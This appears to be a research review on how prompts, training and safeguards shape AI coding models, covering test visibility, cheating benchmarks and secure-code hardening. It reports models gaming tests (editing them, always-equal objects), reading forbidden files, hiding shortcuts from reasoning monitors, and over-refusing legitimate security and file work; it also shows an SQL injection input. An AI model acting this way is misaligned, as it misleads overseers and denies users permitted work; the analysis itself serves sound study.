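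The line counts suggest another explanation. When Phi-4 saw half the tests, its output gained an average of 29.2 lines and lost 9.6 compared with its no-tests version, for a net growth of almost 20 lines. The average number of non-comment lines stayed at 29.7, so nearly all of the growth must have been comments or other text outside that count. Under the ban, the extra lines disappeared. Ministral shows the same pattern with about 12 extra lines. These lines may have been remarks on how the code met the tests, though the averages don't show what they contained. Leaving out such remarks would make the code look much more like the no-tests version even if the model relied on the tests as heavily as before.

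Some churn remained under the ban, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues interpret this as continued adaptation to the tests. But two programs sampled from the same prompt also differ, and the study does not measure by how much. Its two sets of churn figures also differ for three of the models. For GPT-5 nano with all the tests, total churn is 29.1 lines in one set and 16.3 in the other. The ban's effect is the same in both sets apart from rounding, so the error probably does not affect that comparison.

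### Four responses to visible tests

The researchers then read the programs for more than 30 tasks and sorted the models' responses into four strategies. The most common was to refine the code to fit the tests. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests in the prompt, every model wrote code that took an ordinary file path. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and models that saw them wrote code that handled only such addresses. In another task, the models adopted the exact error message the tests checked for.

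A second strategy was to copy material from the tests. OpenCoder had to write a program that raises an error if its input contains no data on countries. It succeeded when shown half the tests but failed when shown all of them, because it wrote `data.get("Countries", {})`, which supplies an empty dictionary instead of raising an error when the data is missing. One of the additional tests contains an empty dictionary under the same name, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that it leaked into the program. That is possible, but Python programmers also very often use an empty dictionary as a default.

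The researchers call the third strategy "quick and dirty programming". Without tests, Phi-4 split a program that writes a data file into four small functions. Whenever tests were visible, it wrote one flat program with at most one helper function. All versions passed, so a pass rate would not reveal the difference, but the version with four functions is easier to reuse. The contents of the prompt suppressed this useful pattern without any change to the model's weights.

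In the remaining cases, mostly simple tasks such as simulating dice rolls, the tests made no real difference. The researchers picked tasks whose measurements varied a lot between prompts, so their sample cannot show how often each strategy occurs in general.

### Whether pretraining explains the result

Next-token training rewards accurate prediction, not success at tasks. Codex wrote worse code when Chen and colleagues included buggy examples in its prompts. A model that used every signal to succeed at the task would have treated those examples as mistakes to avoid.

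Pretraining may still explain the result more simply. In a software repository, code that appears with tests usually passes them, so a good predictor should write code that fits the tests it has just read. Sentences that forbid using those tests are presumably rare in repositories, so a predictor would have learned little about what follows them. But reinforcement learning on tests would also teach a model to satisfy any tests in its prompt. The study compares prompts, not base models with their tuned versions, so it cannot show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

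The models also may not have done anything wrong. Nobody could work out the exact wording of an error message from a description that omits it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its descriptions, and they chose the shorter version of the descriptions, which leaves out usage examples and notes. Part of the low score without tests is therefore due to missing information.

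The ban is ambiguous. The prompt first states that the tests will decide whether the code passes, then forbids their use. A programmer given those instructions might conclude that they shouldn't copy answers from the tests but should still use them to understand the task. The researchers included the ban to discourage trivial copying, so a model that learned the required address format from the tests without copying their answers would have complied with it in that sense.

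Finally, a model may be unable to ignore the tests completely. They are part of the input from which it computes every new token, and ignoring them would mean writing the same program it would have written without them. Models have trouble even with simpler restrictions. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes experiments by university researchers and OpenAI in which models had to follow rules about their written reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 percent, compared with 37.8 to 69.3 percent for rules about the final answer. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted in its reasoning that it had just used it and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced this control more than tenfold. Avoiding a word is a different task from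 ignoring a fact, but the results suggest that models may sometimes break a rule because they can't follow it, rather than because it conflicts with another goal.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Comparing tuned models with their base models would help show how tuning affects whether they follow the ban. Phi-4 gained 31 points from permitted tests and 33 from forbidden ones. If its base model gained 30 points from each, tuning would not have taught Phi-4 to follow the ban. If the base model gained 30 points from permitted tests but only 10 from forbidden ones, tuning would have weakened the ban's effect. Researchers would first have to strip stray text from the base model's outputs.

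Putting another task's tests in the prompt would show whether the content of the tests matters. If Phi-4 still improved, part of its original gain would come from the presence of test code, which might lead it to follow the required output format more closely. If it did not improve, the gain would come from the information in the tests. Researchers could then add the missing details, such as the required error message, to the description and leave the tests out. A gain of similar size would mean that the tests had mostly helped by supplying details that the description lacked.

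Putting the tests in a separate file would also help. The model would then have to open the file to use them, which it could avoid doing, so an inability to ignore text already in its prompt would no longer explain their use.

### When the tests contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests contradict the task description, so that the tests could not merely clarify the task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, with a test that passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes has violated the description. They altered 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to open-source software. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in another they added a test that contradicted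 an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests, and they received feedback after failed attempts.

The prompt told the models to follow the description and to stop if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the repair tasks with one changed answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9 percent, or three problems. Some models edited the tests despite an explicit ban, while others found ways to pass without editing them. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text, so that two incompatible checks both succeeded.

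The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 passed the tests more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt asked them only to implement the description and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest prompt also told them to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain any they found, and not to shape the code to fit them. Under that prompt, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent, while their scores on the original problems did not change significantly.

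A prompt can thus stop one model from using tests almost entirely but have much less effect on another. Several differences might explain why the ban in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study did so little. Their tests contained information that a correct program needed, while a contradictory test contains none, so a model can ignore it and still write a correct program. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also gave the model an alternative. On the repair tasks, strict wording alone lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent, but an option to stop and flag the problem for a person lowered it to 9 percent. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

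Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks. Blocking access to tests to prevent cheating therefore also removes some of their legitimate help.

### Results for newer models

Zhong and colleagues tested models available in 2025. More recent benchmarks measure related behaviour differently, so their figures do not update the *ImpossibleBench* results. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, plants ready-made answers where a model can find them and does not explicitly forbid their use. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports cheating rates of 48 to 82 percent in September. Later results in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* show Claude Opus 5.5 cheating at a rate of 11 percent and Grok at 78 percent.

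On another benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8 percent, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Google reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had an attempted cheating rate of 0.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a success rate of zero, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Some of the strongest models of late 2026 evidently cheat rarely in some settings, but the rates depend heavily on the test.

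One CheatBench case resembles the separate-file experiment. An Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it came across a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, but its next action was to read the file. An inability to ignore text in its prompt cannot explain this, because the designs were not yet there.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The UK's AI Security Institute later found no clear link between capability and cheating in five models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute attributes much of the variation to training techniques, including alignment training. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining determines the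 tendency to cheat and tuning only suppresses it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can check whether a model used forbidden information by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. They might also be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty of this kind was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while solution features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

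Those last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all answers. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while the openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A 61 percent drop in the vocabulary would then mean that the model also wrote much less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

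The solutions show that the penalty changed how the model wrote about shortcuts but did not stop it from taking them. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can cause such an increase by itself.

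Phi-4's missing lines may be a mild case of the same thing. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues told it not to use the tests, Phi-4 wrote about 20 fewer lines of text outside the code, but it solved only four fewer tasks with half the tests and three more with all of them. The comparison is loose, because a prompt does not train a model and the content of the lines is unknown.

Models often leave out what influenced them even without a penalty. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. Google still regards written reasoning as useful for finding misbehaviour. To keep it useful, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read it, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini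 4 Argon*.

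## Restrictions on topics that affect ordinary code

Training a model to avoid a subject can unintentionally make it refuse harmless work that mentions the subject, or do that work less well.

### Political phrases and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the published weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. It wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and combined each task with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The plain version called the model a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company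 based in Taiwan. None of these additions was relevant to the task.

The model answered each combination five times, giving 250 answers for each version of the prompt and 30,250 in all. Another language model then rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With the plain prompt, 19 percent of the answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the relative increase is 43 percent, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for them.

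In one example, the model wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. The code contained hard-coded secret values, handled user data insecurely and was not valid PHP, yet the model's answer described it as following PayPal's best practices. When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, the answer to the same task was secure.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models in the study almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the group was sensitive and that it would focus on the technical task. It then wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but its answer was a one-line refusal. The refusal must be in the weights, since there was nothing else between the model and the researchers that could have produced it. The plans suggest that training had suppressed the model's answers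 without removing its ability to do the work.

### How far the Tibet result can be trusted

The 27.2 percent figure comes from a prompt that mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system, while the 19 percent figure comes from a prompt that mentioned neither. A fairer baseline would be a prompt that mentioned an industrial control system but no location. CrowdStrike's list of phrases allows for that prompt, but the company did not report a score for it.

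The number of versions tested also makes the Tibet figure weak evidence on its own. If none of the added phrases mattered and the true rate was always 19 percent, the highest of the 120 other scores would still typically be about 25 percent, with 250 answers each. It would reach 27.2 percent roughly one time in ten.

CrowdStrike probably has much better evidence than it published. The total of 121 prompt versions fits a design that tests 13 named organisations without a political phrase, and 12 more general descriptions (one of them blank) both without a phrase and with each of eight phrases. Each phrase would then appear in 12 versions, or 3,000 answers. With that many answers, a difference of three percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. The averages for Tibet, Taiwan and the United States would show whether sensitive places have an effect that other places do not.

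The automated judge could also have created part of the difference. One person scored 85 of the answers, and the judge agreed on whether the code was vulnerable in 91 percent of them. The judge's errors would matter if they were more common for some versions of the prompt than for others. For example, code written for a customer in Tibet may mention Tibet in its comments or variable names, and the judge may rate such code more harshly. A check of 85 answers is too small to detect this across 121 versions. Removing these references before scoring would be a better safeguard.

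CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of risk it describes, which is another reason to want independent confirmation. There appears to be no published replication of the study and no repeat on newer models.

### Possible causes

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but offers a hypothesis. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its model to follow the government's positions. The model may then have learned negative associations with certain names, and these may have affected its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks it is unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

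Testing the hypothesis would require DeepSeek's training data, or at least the base model it used to make R1. If the base model also wrote less secure code for customers in Tibet, the cause would lie in pretraining. CrowdStrike examined neither, but it found similar and often stronger effects in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. Meta pretrained that model, so running the original Llama on the same prompts would show whether the effect came from training on R1's responses.

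The change in security may also have nothing to do with political training. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed one grammatical part at a time from security-related programming prompts. Which part they removed and its position in the prompt significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code. The two experiments are not equivalent, because these researchers removed parts of the request itself, while CrowdStrike added details irrelevant to the task. Still, a change in security after a change in wording is not by itself evidence of political bias.

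### Refusals of legitimate security work

Restrictions on hacking are more common than political ones, and they affect people who defend computers as well as those who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. These figures include vague answers without usable detail as well as outright refusals.

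The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with hardening a system (making it harder to break into), 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, and none about reading logs. They refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

Refusals evidently depended more on a request's general subject than on this vocabulary, which Campbell and colleagues call the dominant predictor of refusal. The overall rate of 12.2 percent is possible only if about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such a word, and those requests account for only about one in eight refusals. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell a refused request from an answered one. A classifier that used only these words and any claim of authorization picked out the refused request 57 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A classifier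 that used embeddings of the whole request did so 83 percent of the time.

The models refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who said they were authorized to do the work, compared with 11.6 percent from students who didn't. When the researchers rewrote those requests without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers often make the same claim, so training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests that include it. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 percent for requests with both a claim of authorization and a suspicious word, is based on only about ten requests.

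Models also differ in how readily they write code for the general public. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) gave several models real users' requests that an earlier model had answered with vulnerable code. Cohere's models declined to write any code most often, and Alibaba's Qwen least often. The study interprets Cohere's refusals as a sign of stronger ethical alignment, but they may only have denied users useful programs.

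### Training against planted instructions

An agent that reads files and web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted, such as one to delete a folder. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured how this training affects harmless work by giving models 97 everyday tasks that involved files, messages, banking or travel. These are not programming tasks, but a coding agent also has to find files and call tools.

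The comparison covers three forms of training. StruQ uses supervised examples with markers that separate instructions from data, SecAlign uses DPO, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's own DPO-trained model. The table gives percentages of tasks, and its first three columns of figures describe the model's first action, before it had read any outside text.

| Model and training | Valid action | Refusal | Malformed output | Task completed |
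|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 96.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7 | 8.2 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 97.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7 | 5.2 | 71.1 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the original Llama listed the files and found the report. After SecAlign training, the model replied that it could not access files, although the prompt gave it tools to do so.

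The training data may explain these refusals. In a sample preference pair, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes a planted command to delete everything. The preferred response declines to follow the command but also doesn't show the contents. Training on pairs like this rewards the model for refusing a legitimate request. A better preferred response would show the contents and ignore the command.

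The completion rates are less reliable than the first-action results, because the researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30 percent of later tool results. The StruQ figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. The model failed at the first step on 77 percent of tasks, yet its completion rate was only 6 percentage points below the original model's, and it needed hardly any more steps on average. Either it recovered from most of its errors almost at once, or the figures come from different runs. The figures don't support Li and Zhao's claim that such training destroys basic competence in either case.

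The researchers also tested 61 harmless technical texts that contained words such as "override" or "bypass". The Llama model trained with SecAlign refused 1 of the 30 general texts and 14 of the 31 about security. For example, it accepted directions for overriding a timeout but refused directions for bypassing certificate checks in a development environment. The Llama model trained with StruQ refused about 70 percent of each kind. These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose the texts to include cases that the original models had accepted and the trained ones had refused.

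Meta SecAlign shows that false refusals are not inevitable. Its model never refused at the first step, and it refused 0.2 percent of a separate set of 500 harmless prompts, compared with 0.6 percent for the model it was trained from. All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the much larger models that companies now use as coding agents may respond differently to such training.

### Filters on the newest models

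A restriction can affect ordinary code even if it doesn't change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in the previous version, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

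Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version acknowledges that the classifiers block some benign requests, though fewer than when Fable 5 came out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and that the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the filter therefore still gets code, but from a weaker model. The 60 percent figure does not measure how many of the remaining blocks fall on harmless requests.

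### Leaving the data out

A developer can also try to prevent hacking by not teaching it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and downloadable weights. Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose as it extended the model's training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

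Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In the test, an agent gets the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to take control by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one on 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores of 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

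These percentages, and a score of 57.1 for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, match 19, 17, 7, 18 and 12 successes out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that number. If it has 21, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the version trained with the security material, a difference that could easily be chance. The released model still solved ten more tasks than Kimi K3, compared with twelve more for the uncut version, so most of the improvement came without the security material. General training in coding evidently teaches much of what an attacker needs.

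It isn't clear whether the cuts affected ordinary coding. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company says it retained general coding skills, but keeping coding tasks in the training data does not guarantee that. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 61.2 percent on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95 percent for K3. But the new model also had much more training, which could have hidden a small loss.

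Comparisons with rival models are only suggestive. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that K3.1 Pro is within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 16 points behind on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Selectively reducing the model's hacking ability would produce this pattern. But K3.1 Pro is also 33 points behind on Program Bench, which the same table lists under ordinary coding, so its strengths are uneven for other reasons too.

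Moonshot could settle the question by running both versions on ordinary coding tests and counting the vulnerabilities in the programs they write. The vulnerability count matters because material about attacks also shows which mistakes attackers exploit, so a model trained on less of it may write less secure code even if it never refuses a request.

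## What training for secure code costs in working programs

Security hardening changes a model's training or decoding to make the programs it writes harder to attack, whereas Moonshot tried to make its model worse at attacking software. A program can also become harder to attack because it does less, so researchers measuring the effect of hardening have to check each program for vulnerabilities and also run it to see whether it works.

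### How researchers check code for vulnerabilities

Most studies sort vulnerabilities by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue with more than 400 categories. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection. Suppose a website unsubscribes people by deleting their addresses from a database, and the code pastes the address into the command:

`db.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")`

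A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as an address deletes every user, because the query's condition is then true for every row. The usual fix is to pass the address separately from the query, so that the database treats it as data. A CWE label identifies the weakness to look for, but researchers still need a way to detect it. If their check covers only the weakness that a task targets, it does not count others in the same program.

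A static analyser checks code against a set of rules without running it. The analyser used most often in this research is GitHub's CodeQL, which can flag a database command that contains unchecked text from a visitor. It misses weaknesses that no rule covers, and it often cannot determine how a function will be used. For example, a file path passed as an argument is dangerous only if a stranger, rather than the programmer, chose it.

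Attack tests run the program on malicious input and look for damage. For the website, one would check whether the other users are still in the database. *Toward Secure Code Generation* describes CodeSecEval, a set of 255 Python tasks in 77 CWE categories that have both ordinary tests and tests aimed at the vulnerability. Attack tests miss any attack that nobody thought to include. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker may never have reached the vulnerable part of the program.

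Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, checked by hand how well three static analysers and two language models had judged the security of a sample of programs. They report a sample of 44, but their published counts add up to 42, with 21 vulnerable programs and 21 secure ones.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs found | Secure programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
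| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its results did not distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones. The three analysers together found at most 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, and fewer if any of their findings overlapped.

Human judgments about vulnerabilities can also be disputed. In one of the study's examples of a vulnerability that CodeQL missed, the task asks for a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller. The reported flaw is that the program runs the script without checking it for malicious commands, but any program that does the task has to run the script.

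### Scoring both properties on the same program

Suppose 90 of 100 programs are secure and 80 are correct. If all ten insecure programs are incorrect, 80 are both secure and correct. If all ten are correct, 70 are both. In general, when a share $s$ is secure and a share $c$ is correct, the share that is both is at least $s + c - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of $s$ and $c$.

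Even these limits hold only if the security and correctness figures describe the same programs. Early studies of hardening measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, so a model could score well on security with programs that did not work, without anyone noticing. For example, an unsubscribe function with an empty body contains no SQL injection vulnerability and passes every attack test, because no input can make it delete a subscriber. The secure-and-correct rate, which papers often call secure-pass@1, counts only programs that pass both security and correctness checks.

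### How SVEN steers a model

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, an early and influential hardening method. They started with 803 security fixes from GitHub in nine CWE categories and kept the versions of each function from before and after the fix. In one pair, the insecure version puts a user's text straight into a web page, where a malicious script could run. The secure version first passes the text through `markupsafe.escape`.

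SVEN learns two prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, without changing the model's weights. A prefix is a short sequence of vectors with the same shape as the internal states the model computes when it processes text. The model uses these vectors as if they came from text before the prompt, so they influence every token it generates. Each prefix has about 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model.

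Before training the prefixes, He and Vechev compared the two versions of each function and marked the code that the fix had changed. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\,L_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first part is the ordinary next-token loss, applied only to changed code. It trains the secure prefix to produce the fixed lines and the vulnerable prefix to produce the faulty ones. The second part compares the two prefixes on the same changed tokens. If the secure prefix gives `escape` a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2, the loss is $-\log\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.2}$, or about 0.29. The loss falls as the gap widens. The third part is meant to preserve correctness by penalising any difference from the original model's predictions on unchanged code.

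After training, a developer attaches the secure prefix and discards the other. Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev tested this on CodeGen, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, in 18 scenarios where the model could easily introduce one of the nine weaknesses. They removed duplicates and programs that did not compile, then checked the rest with CodeQL. With the secure prefix, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1 to 92.3 percent.

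He and Vechev measured correctness separately, on HumanEval, and call the results a close match. Pass@1 fell from 14.0 to 11.7 percent, or by about four problems. Pass@100 fell only from 41.6 to 41.0 percent, so the model could still solve almost as many problems in a hundred attempts. A detachable prefix, like an instruction in the prompt, can suppress an ability but not remove it.

The weights in the loss control the trade-off between security and correctness. When He and Vechev raised $w_{\text{CT}}$ above 4, correctness fell sharply. When they raised $w_{\text{KL}}$ above 1.6, the model kept its correctness but security control weakened.

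### What CodeGuard+ changed

The security scenarios for SVEN had no tests of whether the code worked. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built CodeGuard+, a benchmark that includes such tests. They rewrote 91 prompts in 34 CWE categories to make the generated code testable. For example, they changed a prompt for code that copies text into a buffer so that the program must also print the buffer.

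On this benchmark, SVEN raised CodeGen's security rate from 53.7 to 71.9 percent, but the rate of code that was both secure and correct rose only from 26.1 to 29.1 percent. Pass@1 fell by 6.9 points.

SVEN looks weaker here than in the original study partly because CodeGuard+ tests both properties. It also covers 34 categories of weakness, while SVEN was trained on nine. He and Vechev had already found that SVEN helped less with weaknesses it wasn't trained on, raising the security rate from 49.1 to 57.3 percent across 13 such categories.

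Whether a secure program counts as correct also depends on the exact wording of the task. One of the secure programs that He and Vechev present returns 0 when a user asks for an array element that does not exist. Their prompt did not specify a value for that case. CodeGuard+ requires −1, so the same program would count as secure but incorrect.

How the model chose its tokens had a larger effect than SVEN. With beam sampling, which develops several partial programs at once and keeps the more likely ones, the SVEN model reached 36.3 percent, only 2.5 points above CodeGen without SVEN. CodeGen's score of about 33.8 percent was still higher than the SVEN model's score with ordinary sampling.

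Fu and colleagues then added constraints to the decoding. For each prompt, someone specifies what a secure answer should contain, such as a safe function's name or a check on an array index, and the decoder searches for programs that contain it. This raised CodeGen's secure-and-correct rate to 51.3 percent without any training. The result may be somewhat inflated, because some of the benchmark's tests check that the program calls a particular function with particular arguments. A constraint that names that function helps the program pass the test as well as making it secure.

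### Four hardening methods on two larger benchmarks

Dai and colleagues compared four methods on more than 2,300 Python tasks. In addition to SVEN and constrained decoding, they tested SafeCoder, which adds security fixes to ordinary instruction tuning, and PromSec, which revises the prompt. PromSec scans a program for vulnerabilities, uses a second network to repair the code, and has the model write a new prompt from the repaired code. It repeats these steps until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities.

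Dai and colleagues applied the methods to five open models: CodeLlama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral 7B and StarCoder 1B. They tested only PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, because the other methods need access to a model's weights or decoding. The tasks came from the full BigCodeBench and from SecCodePLT+, a set of 1,201 security tasks for which they had a language model write test inputs. They counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found nothing.

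Security results varied greatly with the choice of analyser. For Qwen with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL rated 98.8 percent of programs secure, Bandit 74.8 percent and Bearer 65.4 percent. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec made DeepSeek's and Mistral's code less secure according to Bearer, but more secure according to Bandit.

SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec mostly lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct on BigCodeBench. PromSec cut this share by more than half for Qwen and DeepSeek, though SafeCoder made no significant difference for Qwen. Constrained decoding raised the share for CodeLlama and Mistral, but Dai and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing its constraints after seeing which weaknesses the analysers had found in the original model's programs.

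No method improved results much on SecCodePLT+. It is hard to conclude much from this because nearly all the code failed the tests, and even GPT-4o passed only 8.7 percent of the tasks.

The table gives percentages of BigCodeBench tasks for the two OpenAI models before and after PromSec.

| Outcome | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 32.2 → 24.5 | 37.7 → 35.6 |
| Insecure but working | 18.6 → 7.2 | 22.7 → 10.6 |
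| Not working | 49.2 → 68.3 | 39.6 → 53.8 |

The share of GPT-4o's programs that worked but were insecure fell by more than half, while the share that worked and were secure fell by only two points. But the analysers flagged nearly as many of its programs as before. Bearer's security rate rose from 64.0 to 68.6 percent, and Bandit's fell from 74.8 to 74.5. Many of the insecure programs therefore probably stayed insecure and merely stopped working, so a programmer who repaired one would have a working program that was still vulnerable.

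Dai and colleagues also propose a score called SAFE, which gives secure programs partial credit for passing some of their tests. They report that PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's score by 28 percent, but the drop from 0.4445 to 0.381 is 14 percent.

### How often working code stopped working

An earlier version of the study by Dai and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025), gives detailed results for programs that worked before hardening. For BigCodeBench programs that were also secure before hardening, a table gives the percentage that stopped working but remained secure.

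| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 69 | 73 | 34 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 34 | 21 | 17 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59 | 28 | 40 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 84 | 9 | 62 |
| StarCoder 1B | 68 | 53 | 58 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | – | – | 31 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 17 |

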